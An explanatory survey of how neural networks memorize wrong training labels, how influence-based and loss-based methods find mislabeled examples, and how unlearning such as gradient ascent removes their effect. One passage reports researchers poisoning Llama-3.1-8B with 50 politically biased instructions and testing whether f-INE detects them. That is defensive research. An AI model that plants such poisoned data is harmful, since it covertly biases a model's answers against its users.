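# Removing the influence of noisy training labels through machine unlearning and neuron pruning

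## Label noise and the idea of correcting a trained model

Label noise means wrong labels in a model's training data. A neural network trained on such data tends to fit the wrong labels along with the right ones, which makes it less accurate on new data. The standard fix is to clean the data and retrain from scratch. Machine unlearning is an attempt to avoid the computation of retraining by changing the trained network so that it behaves as if it had never seen the mislabeled examples. Neuron pruning, which switches off chosen units in the network, is one way to do this. Most of the research concerns image classifiers of modest size.

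### How a classifier learns from labels

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class. These probabilities depend on the classifier's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color pictures in ten classes such as cat, dog, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

For each training picture, the network computes class probabilities, and a loss function measures how badly they match the label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labeled class. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and training a network on CIFAR-10 may take 200 epochs.

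Let $p$ be the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ a list with a 1 for the labeled class and 0 everywhere else. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the label affects the gradient only through the difference $p - y$, which is computed the same way whether the label is right or wrong. Suppose a picture of a cat is labeled "dog", and the network gives cat 0.7 and dog 0.2. The difference is +0.7 for cat and −0.8 for dog, so the update pushes the cat score down and the dog score up.

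### Where wrong labels come from, and the four kinds

*COLUR* (Sui, Hu and colleagues) traces label noise to mistakes by human or automatic annotators and to images too ambiguous for a single definite label. Developers who cannot afford expert annotation often take labels from online searches or crowdsourcing, and these contain many errors. Mistakes can also be systematic. In an example from *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), annotators misread the guidelines for telling two classes apart.

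Researchers distinguish four kinds of label noise:

- Symmetric noise: the wrong label is a random draw from the classes. A picture of a truck carries the label "frog", and might as easily have carried "cat" or "dog".
- Asymmetric noise: annotators mistake a class for a particular similar class. Pictures of maple trees carry the label "oak".
- Instance-dependent noise: the chance of a wrong label depends on the content of the example. A blurred, half-hidden cat is more likely to carry the label "dog" than a sharp portrait of one.
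- Open-set noise: the example belongs to none of the known classes but carries one of their labels anyway. A picture of a maple tree sits in CIFAR-10, which has no class for trees, under the label "frog".

Researchers define symmetric noise in two ways. Some draw the new label only from the wrong classes, and others draw it from all classes, so the new label is sometimes correct. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) distinguish the two in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. With ten classes, redrawing 80% of the labels from all classes makes only about 72% of the dataset's labels wrong. Noise rates from different papers may therefore not match exactly. Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, describe one convention in words and give the formula for the other.

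Kinds of label noise differ in how regular they are. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, point out that randomly mislabeled examples share no common signal, so a network can fit them only one at a time. By contrast, a network can partly learn a consistent error, such as confusing maples with oaks, as if it were a real pattern. Instance-dependent noise also has structure, and it is probably closer to what human annotators produce. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that simpler noise models treat all examples of a class as equally likely to be mislabeled, whereas in practice hard or degraded inputs are mislabeled more often.

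Most experiments add the noise artificially so that the experimenter knows exactly which labels are wrong. There are also real noisy datasets, such as Food-101N, which has about 310,000 pictures of food in 101 classes, with an estimated 20% of the labels wrong.

Label noise can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Sui and colleagues trained a classifier on 40% of CIFAR-10, then continued training on the remaining 60%, which contained symmetric label noise. Test accuracy was 84.8% with a tenth of the labels in the second part wrong, 79.3% with a quarter wrong, 45.8% with three quarters wrong and 30.0% with nine tenths wrong.

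### Memorization, and why it usually comes late

Neural networks can fit even random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. A small version of Inception, an image network, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

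The networks can do this because they have so many weights. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters that can reproduce any labeling of $n$ examples, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10, where $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 3,072, this is about 103,000 parameters, and the Inception network had 1.65 million. The construction proves only that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training found such weights in the experiments.

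Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network has to memorize them, which means fitting each training example's label individually rather than through a pattern shared with other examples. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) deliberately left this intuitive notion without a formal definition in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. For mislabeled examples, though, memorization can be measured by counting predictions. The memorized fraction is the share of mislabeled training examples for which the network predicts the wrong label they carry. The retained fraction is the share for which it still predicts the true class. The two need not add up to one, since the network may predict a third class. Baygorrea and Gomes caution that a network that confuses cats with dogs for ordinary reasons will sometimes match an example's wrong label by chance, without having memorized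 anything.

In most experiments the retained fraction is high early in training, and the memorized fraction overtakes it later. Liu and colleagues flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network. At first it predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled pictures, but by the end it had memorized the wrong labels. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) reports that, with 20% symmetric noise on the same dataset, a network had memorized almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50. Memorization also reduces accuracy on held-out data, which Arpit and colleagues found peaked before the network had fitted its noisy training set and then declined.

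The explanation lies in $p - y$, the difference between prediction and label. At the start of training, this difference has a similar size for every example, so the gradient points roughly in the average direction across all examples. Correct labels largely determine that direction because they are in the majority and consistent with one another. *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same effect as the clean majority cancelling the contribution of the mislabeled examples. As the network learns to predict the clean labels, $p$ approaches $y$ for those examples and they contribute less to the gradient. Meanwhile, the difference grows for mislabeled examples. They then dominate the gradient, and the network begins to memorize their labels.

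Liu and colleagues proved that both phases also occur outside deep networks, in a linear classifier that separates two compact clusters of points in high dimensions. Gradient descent first improves the classifier's accuracy on the mislabeled points, measured against their true classes. If training continues long enough, the classifier memorizes every noisy label.

This order has at least one exception. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They computed each update from the entire training set, whereas most training uses small batches. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones. A three-layer network trained with the same kind of update on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, also fitted the wrong labels first early in training.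 Liu and Lu suggest that, with full-dataset updates, each wrong label can influence the updates more strongly than each clean one.

Stopping training early would avoid much of the memorization, but it cannot help once a model is trained. Encouragingly for repairing a finished model, memorization does not seem to erase what the network learned about the clean data. Zhang and colleagues found that test accuracy declined gradually as they randomized more of the labels, even though the networks fitted every label they received. Liu and Lu recovered the correct arithmetic rule from the weights of networks trained with 80% of the answers wrong. If a network retains what it learned about the clean data, a repair needs only to remove or suppress what it memorized from the wrong labels.

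### The repair problem

Santana and Cordeiro set out the problem in a form that most of the literature shares. Let $A$ be the training procedure.

- $D$ is the full training set, wrong labels included.
- $D_f$ is the forget set, the examples whose influence is to go. In the simplest case these are the mislabeled ones.
- $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ is the retain set, everything else.
- $\theta_o = A(D)$ is the noisy model, trained on all the data.
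- $\theta_r = A(D_r)$ is the retrained model, trained from scratch on the retain set only.

An unlearning algorithm $U$ starts from the noisy model and produces a new one:

$$\theta_u = U(\theta_o, D_f, D_r)$$

$\theta_u$ should give outputs like those of the retrained model $\theta_r$ but take much less computation to obtain. The comparison uses outputs rather than individual weights because networks with quite different weights can behave alike.

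The usual reason not to retrain is the computation required, since unlearning may take a few epochs where training took hundreds. Mozafari and colleagues stress that the organization holding the model may no longer have the data, for privacy or licensing reasons. Goel and colleagues mention the wish to keep a deployed service running. They also raise the deeper problem that developers will often identify only part of the bad data, so the retain set still contains wrong labels and the retrained model learns from them.

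### Privacy and correction are different aims

Unlearning began as a response to privacy law. When a person asks a company to delete their data, the company must also remove the data's influence from its models. Success in that setting means that no trace of the data remains, so a model retrained without the data is the gold standard almost by definition. Auditors may test an unlearned model with membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data.

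Corrective unlearning undoes the harm done by bad data and is judged by whether accuracy returns. Goel and colleagues point out that deleting private but correct data typically lowers accuracy somewhat, whereas deleting wrong labels should improve it. The mislabeled examples don't need to be kept secret, so a corrected model may retain traces of them as long as its predictions are right. Goel and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on the data affected by the errors, such as pictures of cats and dogs whose labels were swapped, and separately on everything else, to check that the correction has not caused new errors. Santana and Cordeiro likewise report test accuracy and running time but not membership inference. Good results on such measures do not show that a method would satisfy a deletion request.

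### Neurons, pruning and fine-tuning

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which feeds the next layer. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a small set of weights slides across the whole picture and produces a grid of activations called a channel. Neuron pruning switches off chosen neurons or channels by setting their weights or outputs to zero. The effect is simple in the two-layer networks of Liu and Lu, where the output is a sum of one term per neuron (plus a constant) and pruning a neuron deletes its term. In deeper networks, later layers depend on the missing activation, so the effect is harder to predict. Fine-tuning means continuing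 to train an existing network for a short time on chosen data, often with small steps. It can repair a network on its own, or it can follow pruning so that the remaining neurons compensate for the missing ones.

### Measuring how much a repair recovers

A corrected accuracy of 80% may be excellent or poor, depending on where the model started and how well it could have done. Mozafari and colleagues use the recovery rate, the share of the gap between the noisy model and a clean-data model that the correction closes:

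$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{corrected} - \text{noisy}}{\text{clean} - \text{noisy}}$$

They trained CLIP, an image network that had already learned from a large collection of other pictures, on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise. The noisy model scored 51.9% on the test set. Subtracting an estimated "corruption" direction from its weights raised the score to 91.8%. A model trained only on the correctly labeled examples scored 98.4%. This is the model that retraining would produce with a perfectly identified forget set, and it was not trained on the mislabeled pictures with corrected labels. The correction therefore recovered 39.9 of the 46.5 points between the noisy and clean-data models, a recovery rate of about 86%.

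The recovery rate can also be negative. As a control, Mozafari and colleagues changed the weights of a ResNet-18, trained from scratch with 40% symmetric noise, by a similar amount in a random direction. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 9.9%, against 87.4% for the clean-data model, which gives a rate of about −183%. When the gap between the noisy-data and clean-data models is small, even a small change in accuracy produces a large percentage. With 10% noise on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the noisy-data CLIP model had an accuracy of 88.2% and the clean-data model 90.2%. Fine-tuning on a small clean set lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, but the recovery rate was −55%. The rate therefore means little without the underlying accuracies, and averaging it over many settings can hide this problem.

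### Where a repair can act

Developers can correct a trained model by finding the mislabeled examples, deleting or relabeling them, and training a little further. They can also shift the weights directly, as in the CLIP case, or alter the activations by filtering out directions that mislabeled data introduced. Pruning removes neurons, on the assumption that some of them carry much more of the memorized labels than others. Which of these methods a developer can use depends largely on whether the training data still exist and whether anyone knows which labels are wrong.

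## Finding the mislabeled examples

Most repairs need a forget set, so the first step is to decide which training examples are probably mislabeled. Large datasets have too many pictures to inspect one by one, so detection methods score each example and sort the dataset by score. A person can then check the highest-ranked examples, or a program can delete them. Some scores use only the network's predictions. Others come from data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to the model, usually from gradients and sometimes from neuron activations.

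### Influence functions

The direct way to measure an example's contribution is to delete it, retrain and compare the two models. Doing this for every training example in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 retrainings. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining by using influence functions, a tool from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s.

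Let $\ell(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ when the weights are $\theta$, and let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $n$ training examples. Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize $R$, so that $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$. Now add a small extra amount $\epsilon$ of the loss on $z$. At the new minimum,

$$\nabla R(\theta) + \epsilon \nabla \ell(z, \theta) = 0$$

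Let $\Delta$ be the change in the weights. For a small change, $\nabla R$ has gone from zero to about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Substituting this and solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

Deleting $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. To find out what the deletion does to the loss on some other example $z'$, multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of that loss:

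$$\text{change in loss on } z' \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \ell(z', \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient on the right is the push that $z$ gave the weights during training. The inverse Hessian converts the removal of that push into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions that the other examples constrain only weakly. The gradient on the left converts that change into a change in loss.

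For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which is its prediction for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss is half the squared distance. The best value is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The formula estimates that deleting the 10 will change the prediction by (4 − 10)/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, since the mean of the other three numbers is 2. The formula divides by $n$ where the exact answer divides by $n - 1$, so the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

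The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, but neither is generally true of a deep neural network. The Hessian is also enormous because it has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 2.7 trillion entries for the small Inception network that memorized random labels. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by computing products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They use many such products to approximate $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$. When the Hessian has no usable inverse, they add a small constant to its diagonal, which is called damping.

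### Self-influence

A developer can look for wrong labels by setting $z'$ equal to $z$, which gives an example's self-influence, the estimated rise in the model's loss on that example when it is deleted from the training data. Deleting one correctly labeled picture of a cat hardly raises the loss on it, because the network still learns from the other cat pictures to call it a cat. If the picture is labeled "frog", probably nothing else in the dataset supports that label, so deleting the Picture raises the loss on it sharply.

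In the model with four numbers, the self-influence of the 10 is (4 − 10)²/4 = 9, while the 1, 2 and 3 score 2.25, 1 and 0.25. The 10 scores far higher than the rest, but it would score the same if it were a correct measurement of something rare.

Koh and Liang tested the idea on 4,147 emails from the Enron1 spam dataset. They flipped a random 10% of the labels, trained a logistic regression (a classifier with one layer of weights), and simulated a person who checks the emails in order of score and corrects any wrong label. Across 40 repetitions, sorting by self-influence repaired the dataset with fewer checks than sorting by training loss or checking at random. Logistic regression satisfies the derivation's assumptions, so this result does not show that the method works in deep networks.

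### TracIn: adding up gradients during training

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by looking at the training run itself. Suppose gradient descent takes a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$. The weights change by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z, \theta)$, and so the loss on $z'$ falls by about

$$\eta\, \nabla \ell(z', \theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(z, \theta)$$

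The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so learning $z$ also helps with $z'$. TracIn estimates the influence of $z$ on $z'$ by adding up these reductions over every step that used $z$. In the idealized version, which uses the exact changes in loss, the influences of all the training examples on $z'$ add up to the total fall in the loss on $z'$ during training.

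Replaying every step is impractical, so Garima and colleagues use checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers commonly save during training. With $k$ checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, the self-influence of an example is

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \lVert \nabla \ell(z, \theta_i) \rVert^2$$

This is a sum of squared gradient lengths, so an example scores high if the network kept having to adjust its weights to fit it. The method approximates training as plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of such methods, calls unrealistic because real training uses batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

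### How memorization hides a wrong label

The output layer of a classifier shows what the score responds to. Let $h$ be the list of activations that feed this layer. With $p - y$ again the difference between prediction and label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the layer's weights is the matrix $(p - y)h^\top$, and its squared length is

$$\lVert p - y \rVert^2\, \lVert h \rVert^2$$

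Suppose there are three classes and the network predicts $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. If the label is the first class, $p - y$ is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ and its squared length is 0.14. If the example is mislabeled as the third class, $p - y$ is $(0.7, 0.2, -0.9)$ and its squared length is 1.34. With the same activations, the mislabeled example scores almost ten times as high.

The difference lasts only until the network learns to predict the wrong label. The table below tracks a clean and a mislabeled picture of the first class through a hypothetical training run.

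| Checkpoint | Clean: prediction | Clean: $\lVert p-y \rVert^2$ | Mislabeled as class 3: prediction | Mislabeled: $\lVert p-y \rVert^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.67 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.67 |
| Early | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.14 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 1.34 |
| Middle | (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | 0.02 | (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) | 0.42 |
| End | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.0006 | (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 0.0006 |

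An untrained network gives a correctly labeled picture and a mislabeled one the same score because it has not learned anything yet. A network that has memorized the wrong label also gives them the same score, because it fits both labels equally well. The scores differ only at checkpoints between these two stages.

An inverse Hessian may help somewhat at the end of training, since it magnifies gradients in directions that few other examples constrain. But if the Hessian has no negative curvature, damping it by $\lambda$ limits self-influence to at most $\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert^2 / (n\lambda)$. The score therefore vanishes as the gradient does, and small numerical errors can then determine the ranking.

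Garima and colleagues recommend sampling checkpoints most often where the loss is falling fastest. They advise against relying on the final model or on checkpoints from the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than the last checkpoint did.

Their main detection test used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network. They changed the label on 10% of the training images, each to the wrong class that a model trained on the correct labels had rated most likely. Training on these labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%, but accuracy on the noisy training set reached 99.6%, so the network had memorized nearly all the wrong labels. TracIn, applied to the last layer at every 30th checkpoint, placed more than 80% of the mislabeled images in the top fifth of its ranking.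 Influence functions, also applied only to the last layer, placed fewer than half of them there.

The 30th checkpoint turned up more mislabeled deer and frogs, and the 150th turned up more mislabeled trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. A developer who kept only one checkpoint would miss more wrong labels in some classes than in others.

### Cheaper signals

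Three common detection methods need no gradients for individual examples.

**Small-loss selection** treats examples with a small loss as clean and the rest as suspect. It relies on networks usually fitting correct labels before incorrect ones. In the early row of the table, the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 for the clean picture and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 for the mislabeled one. The developer has to stop training before the network memorizes the wrong labels and closes this gap, and needs an estimate of the noise rate or another way to choose the cutoff. Computing the losses takes only one pass through the dataset with an early checkpoint.

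**Area under the margin** averages each example's margin over the training epochs. The margin is the network's raw score for the labeled class, before conversion to probabilities, minus its highest raw score for any other class. The average tends to be low or negative for mislabeled examples. In the early row of the table, the clean picture has a margin of ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 and the mislabeled one has a margin of ln(0.1/0.7) = −1.95. By the end both margins are about 4.6, so including too many late epochs in the average makes mislabeled examples harder to distinguish. To choose a cutoff, the developer can assign some training examples to a fictitious extra class. Those labels are certainly wrong, so the developer can use their margins to estimate the margins of other mislabeled examples in the same training run.

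**Confident learning** avoids the problem of memorization by using predictions on held-out data. The developer splits the dataset into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts. Each model then predicts the labels of the part it has not seen. For each class, the method averages the predicted probability of that class over the examples labeled with it and uses the result as a threshold. If pictures labeled "dog" receive an average dog probability of 0.8, a picture labeled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.85 is probably a mislabeled dog. Counting such cases also helps estimate which classes annotators confuse. The method works without a record of the original training, but the developer has to train several new models.

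A developer who has only the finished model, with no saved checkpoints, has to train on the noisy data again to get TracIn scores or margins. That may take as much compute as the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

Gradients may add little information beyond the loss. With $K$ classes and a probability $p_y$ for the labeled class, $\lVert p - y \rVert^2$ lies between $\frac{K}{K-1}(1 - p_y)^2$ and $2(1 - p_y)^2$. So apart from the length of $h$, the last-layer TracIn score depends almost entirely on the same probability that determines the loss. Averaging over checkpoints may account for much of TracIn's advantage, and the loss can be averaged just as easily. Influence did outperform the loss in the spam experiment, but that experiment used a one-layer model and an inverse Hessian, which TracIn lacks.

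### Are influence estimates stable in deep networks?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of actual retraining. Their main measure was the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They began with a tiny network on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the exact Hessian. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

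Correlations were generally lower in larger networks. On CIFAR-10, Basu and colleagues trained networks with weight decay and ranked the 40 training examples with the most influence on a chosen test picture. For the test picture with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.69 in LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and 0.36 in the much deeper ResNet-50. For a test picture with a median loss, it was 0.09 in ResNet-50. Weight decay did not always help. In VGG13, another convolutional network, the correlation for the high-loss picture was higher without it. On ImageNet, the correlations for two random test pictures were below 0.15.

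The ImageNet failure may be partly due to the comparison with retraining, which mixes the effect of deleting an example with the effect of training for longer. Deleting one picture out of 1.2 million changes the model very little, whereas training for two more epochs on all the data changed the loss on one test picture by 0.679.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the result of retraining. They found that three differences explained most of the mismatch. A network retrained from scratch may settle at a different minimum, while the influence calculation stays close to the existing weights. Damping keeps the calculation closer still, and the original network had usually not reached a minimum. The errors from approximating the network as linear and from approximating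 the inverse Hessian were much smaller.

They propose a different standard of comparison, the proximal Bregman response function. Start from the trained weights $\theta^s$ and find the weights that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) - \epsilon\, \ell(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

Here $D_i$ measures how far the new prediction on training example $i$ is from the old one. The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the last keeps the weights near their old values. The result is roughly a model that fits $z$ somewhat less well, with its other predictions changed as little as possible.

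The estimates did well against this standard. For ResNet-20 on a tenth of MNIST, the Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, was 0.81, compared with 0.09 against retraining from scratch and 0.02 against continued training from the existing weights. For AlexNet, another convolutional network, the three correlations were 0.99, −0.16 and 0.51. Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 random examples in each experiment, so the correlations are imprecise, but the gap between the two standards is large.

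This reply is fairly convincing for finding wrong labels. A detector only has to rank wrong labels above correct ones, without predicting what retraining would do, and a label that can be removed without disturbing the model's other predictions may well have been memorized. But the mismatch still matters for unlearning, which aims to match the retrained model. In *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) altered training images along directions derived from influence functions to make a ResNet-18 forget a random set of CIFAR-10 pictures. The method failed their test of direct deletion in all three runs, which suggests that an influence estimate that helps to find an example may not be much use for removing it.

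### f-INE and the randomness of training

Scores also vary between training runs. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, changing only the order of the first two pictures of one class. One of these pictures had high influence when it came early and much lower influence when it came later. This happened with influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. TRAK compresses each gradient to a short list of numbers, treats the network as approximately linear and averages the results over several trained models.

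Their own method, f-INE, treats influence as a statistical test. During a single training run, it repeatedly measures how well the gradient of a batch aligns with the gradient of a test example. Some of the batches include the training example in question and others do not. If the two sets of measurements look alike, the example makes no difference beyond the usual randomness. If they are easy to tell apart, the example is influential. With a false alarm rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$, the score is

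$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If both error rates are 16%, $\mu$ is about 2, which means that the two sets of measurements behave like bell curves whose centers lie two standard deviations apart. The method tries many thresholds and keeps the value of $\mu$ with the largest magnitude.

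To test detection, Panda and colleagues mislabeled a random 20% of MNIST, trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and ranked the examples by self-influence. f-INE found practically the same share of wrong labels as TracIn, with an average advantage of 0.05%. It beat influence functions by 3.83% and TRAK by 13.85%. On CIFAR-10 it again did about as well as TracIn, and its advantage was 14.04% over influence functions and 10.21% over TRAK. TRAK was therefore the weakest method on one dataset and influence functions on the other. (The paper is inconsistent about the CIFAR-10 network: the main text names ResNet-18, and the implementation notes name a pretrained MobileNetV2.)

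So f-INE's benefit here is stability more than detection. Its recall varied less across three CIFAR-10 runs than that of the other methods. The computation for f-INE and TracIn grows linearly with the number of weights, while for exact influence functions it grows with the cube of that number. The comparison covered only attribution methods, so it does not show whether any of them would beat averaging the loss over early epochs.

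### What detection errors do to the forget set

Even an accurate detector can produce a poor forget set when wrong labels are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the wrong labels in a dataset of 50,000 examples and falsely flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | 20% noise | 2% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the dataset | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels flagged | 9,000 | 900 |
| Correct labels flagged | 2,000 | 2,450 |
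| Total flagged | 11,000 | 3,350 |
| Share of flagged labels that are wrong | 82% | 27% |
| Wrong labels left in the retain set | 1,000 | 100 |

With 20% noise, 82% of the examples in the forget set are mislabeled, and deleting the set would leave 39,000 examples, of which 2.6% are mislabeled. With 2% noise, the same detector flags nearly three correct labels for every wrong one. Fewer than half the flagged labels are wrong whenever the noise rate is below about 5.3%. For 82% of the flagged labels to be wrong at 2% noise, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%.

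These assumed error rates are optimistic compared with TracIn's result on CIFAR-10, where the top fifth of the ranking held 10,000 pictures. If that fifth contained 80% of the 5,000 wrong labels, then 4,000 pictures in it were mislabeled and 6,000 were not, a false alarm rate of 13%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the flagged examples are handled. If a person reviews them, each false alarm wastes a few seconds, and checking 3,350 pictures is still far less work than checking 50,000. If a program deletes them automatically, the model loses correctly labeled examples, which can lower its accuracy. Koh and Liang intended for a person to review the flagged examples, as did Garima and colleagues.

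### Rare examples and hard examples

Correct labels that get flagged tend to belong to unusual examples, because the score is computed from the given label and the network's prediction, not the true class. If the network assigns a probability of only 0.1 to the correct label of a rare dog breed, the loss, margin and gradient may be the same as for a wrong label. A developer who deletes high-scoring examples may therefore remove most of what the network could have learned about that breed.

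As an extreme case, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on hospital data from about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission, after removing all but four of the children from the training set. The model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of those errors, each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Their labels were correct, but they were influential because they were the only children in the training data.

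*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats an earlier observation that some outliers have very large gradients, which makes their influence look greater than it is. A common remedy is to divide each gradient by its length before taking the dot product. This helps when comparing two different examples but not with self-influence, because any gradient compared with itself then scores 1.

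Instance-dependent noise causes the opposite problem. Wrong labels get ordinary scores because the network's predictions are also uncertain for pictures that annotators find hard. Suppose it predicts $(0.40, 0.35, 0.25)$ for a blurred picture of the first class. The squared length of $p - y$ is 0.55 with the correct label and 0.65 with the second class as the label. The clear picture in the earlier example gave 0.14 and 1.34. A correct label therefore scores about four times as high on the blurred picture as on the clear one, and only slightly below a wrong label on the same blurred picture, so no threshold separates these cases well.

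Consistent mistakes are even harder to detect. If annotators label 40% of the maples "oak", a network may learn to give maples an oak probability of about 0.4, and the wrong labels no longer look surprising. Influence functions have a further weakness here. Garima and colleagues note that deleting one of several near copies changes almost nothing, even if together they matter a great deal. Similarly, when a group of similar maples has the same wrong label, the self-influence of each one can be low. Held-out predictions do not solve this problem, because the models that make them are trained on data with the same mistakes.

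### Wrong labels in preference data

The same calculation applies to reward models, which developers use in training chatbots. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked the better one. It gives each answer a score $r$, and a standard loss is $-\ln s$, where $s$ is the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice, computed from the difference $d$ between the two scores. The squared length of the gradient is

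$$(1 - s)^2\, \lVert \nabla d \rVert^2$$

If the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.9, the first factor is 0.01 when the annotator chose that answer and 0.81 when they chose the other. If the two answers are nearly equal in quality and the probability is 0.55, the factor is 0.20 for a correct label and 0.30 for a wrong one. Self-influence should therefore identify clear mistakes more easily than mistakes between answers of similar quality. A high score may also mean only that the annotator's taste differs from the majority's, in which case there is no mistake to correct.

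Panda and colleagues tested detection in a language model, though with poisoned instructions instead of wrong preference labels. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset to which they had added 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden. f-INE placed more than 60% of the biased examples in the top fifth of its ranking, against 44% for LESS, a variant of TracIn adapted to language models. Both methods ranked the training data by its influence on ten test questions about Biden, so an auditor would have to know in advance which bias to look for.

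## Unlearning when the mislabeled examples are known

If detection has worked perfectly, the forget set contains every mislabeled example and nothing else. Some unlearning methods then train the model directly away from the wrong labels, while others train it only on the correct ones and let the influence of the wrong ones fade.

We can compare them on a picture of a cat labeled "dog", using a network with the classes cat, dog and frog. After training, the network has memorized this label and predicts (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). The difference $p - y$ between the prediction and the label determines how training shifts the raw scores, and here it is (0.01, −0.02, 0.01). In the formulas below, $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the average losses on the forget set and the retain set, and $\eta$ is the step size.

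### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent, or NegGrad, runs training backward on the forget set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla L_f(\theta)$$

For the cat picture, gradient ascent lowers the dog score and raises the cat and frog scores in proportion to their current probabilities. The method needs neither the correct label nor the retain set. If the network still gives "cat" a higher probability than "frog", ascent tends to make it predict "cat".

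The steps, however, are too small at first and too large later. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a well-memorized example has a gradient close to zero, so ascent at first has little effect. The gradient grows as the dog probability falls, and by the time the prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), $p - y$ is about 44 times as long as it was at the start. The process doesn't stop on its own, because the loss, $-\ln p_{\text{dog}}$, rises without limit as the dog probability approaches zero. Ascent also damages the model's predictions on other pictures, because the same weights classify them.

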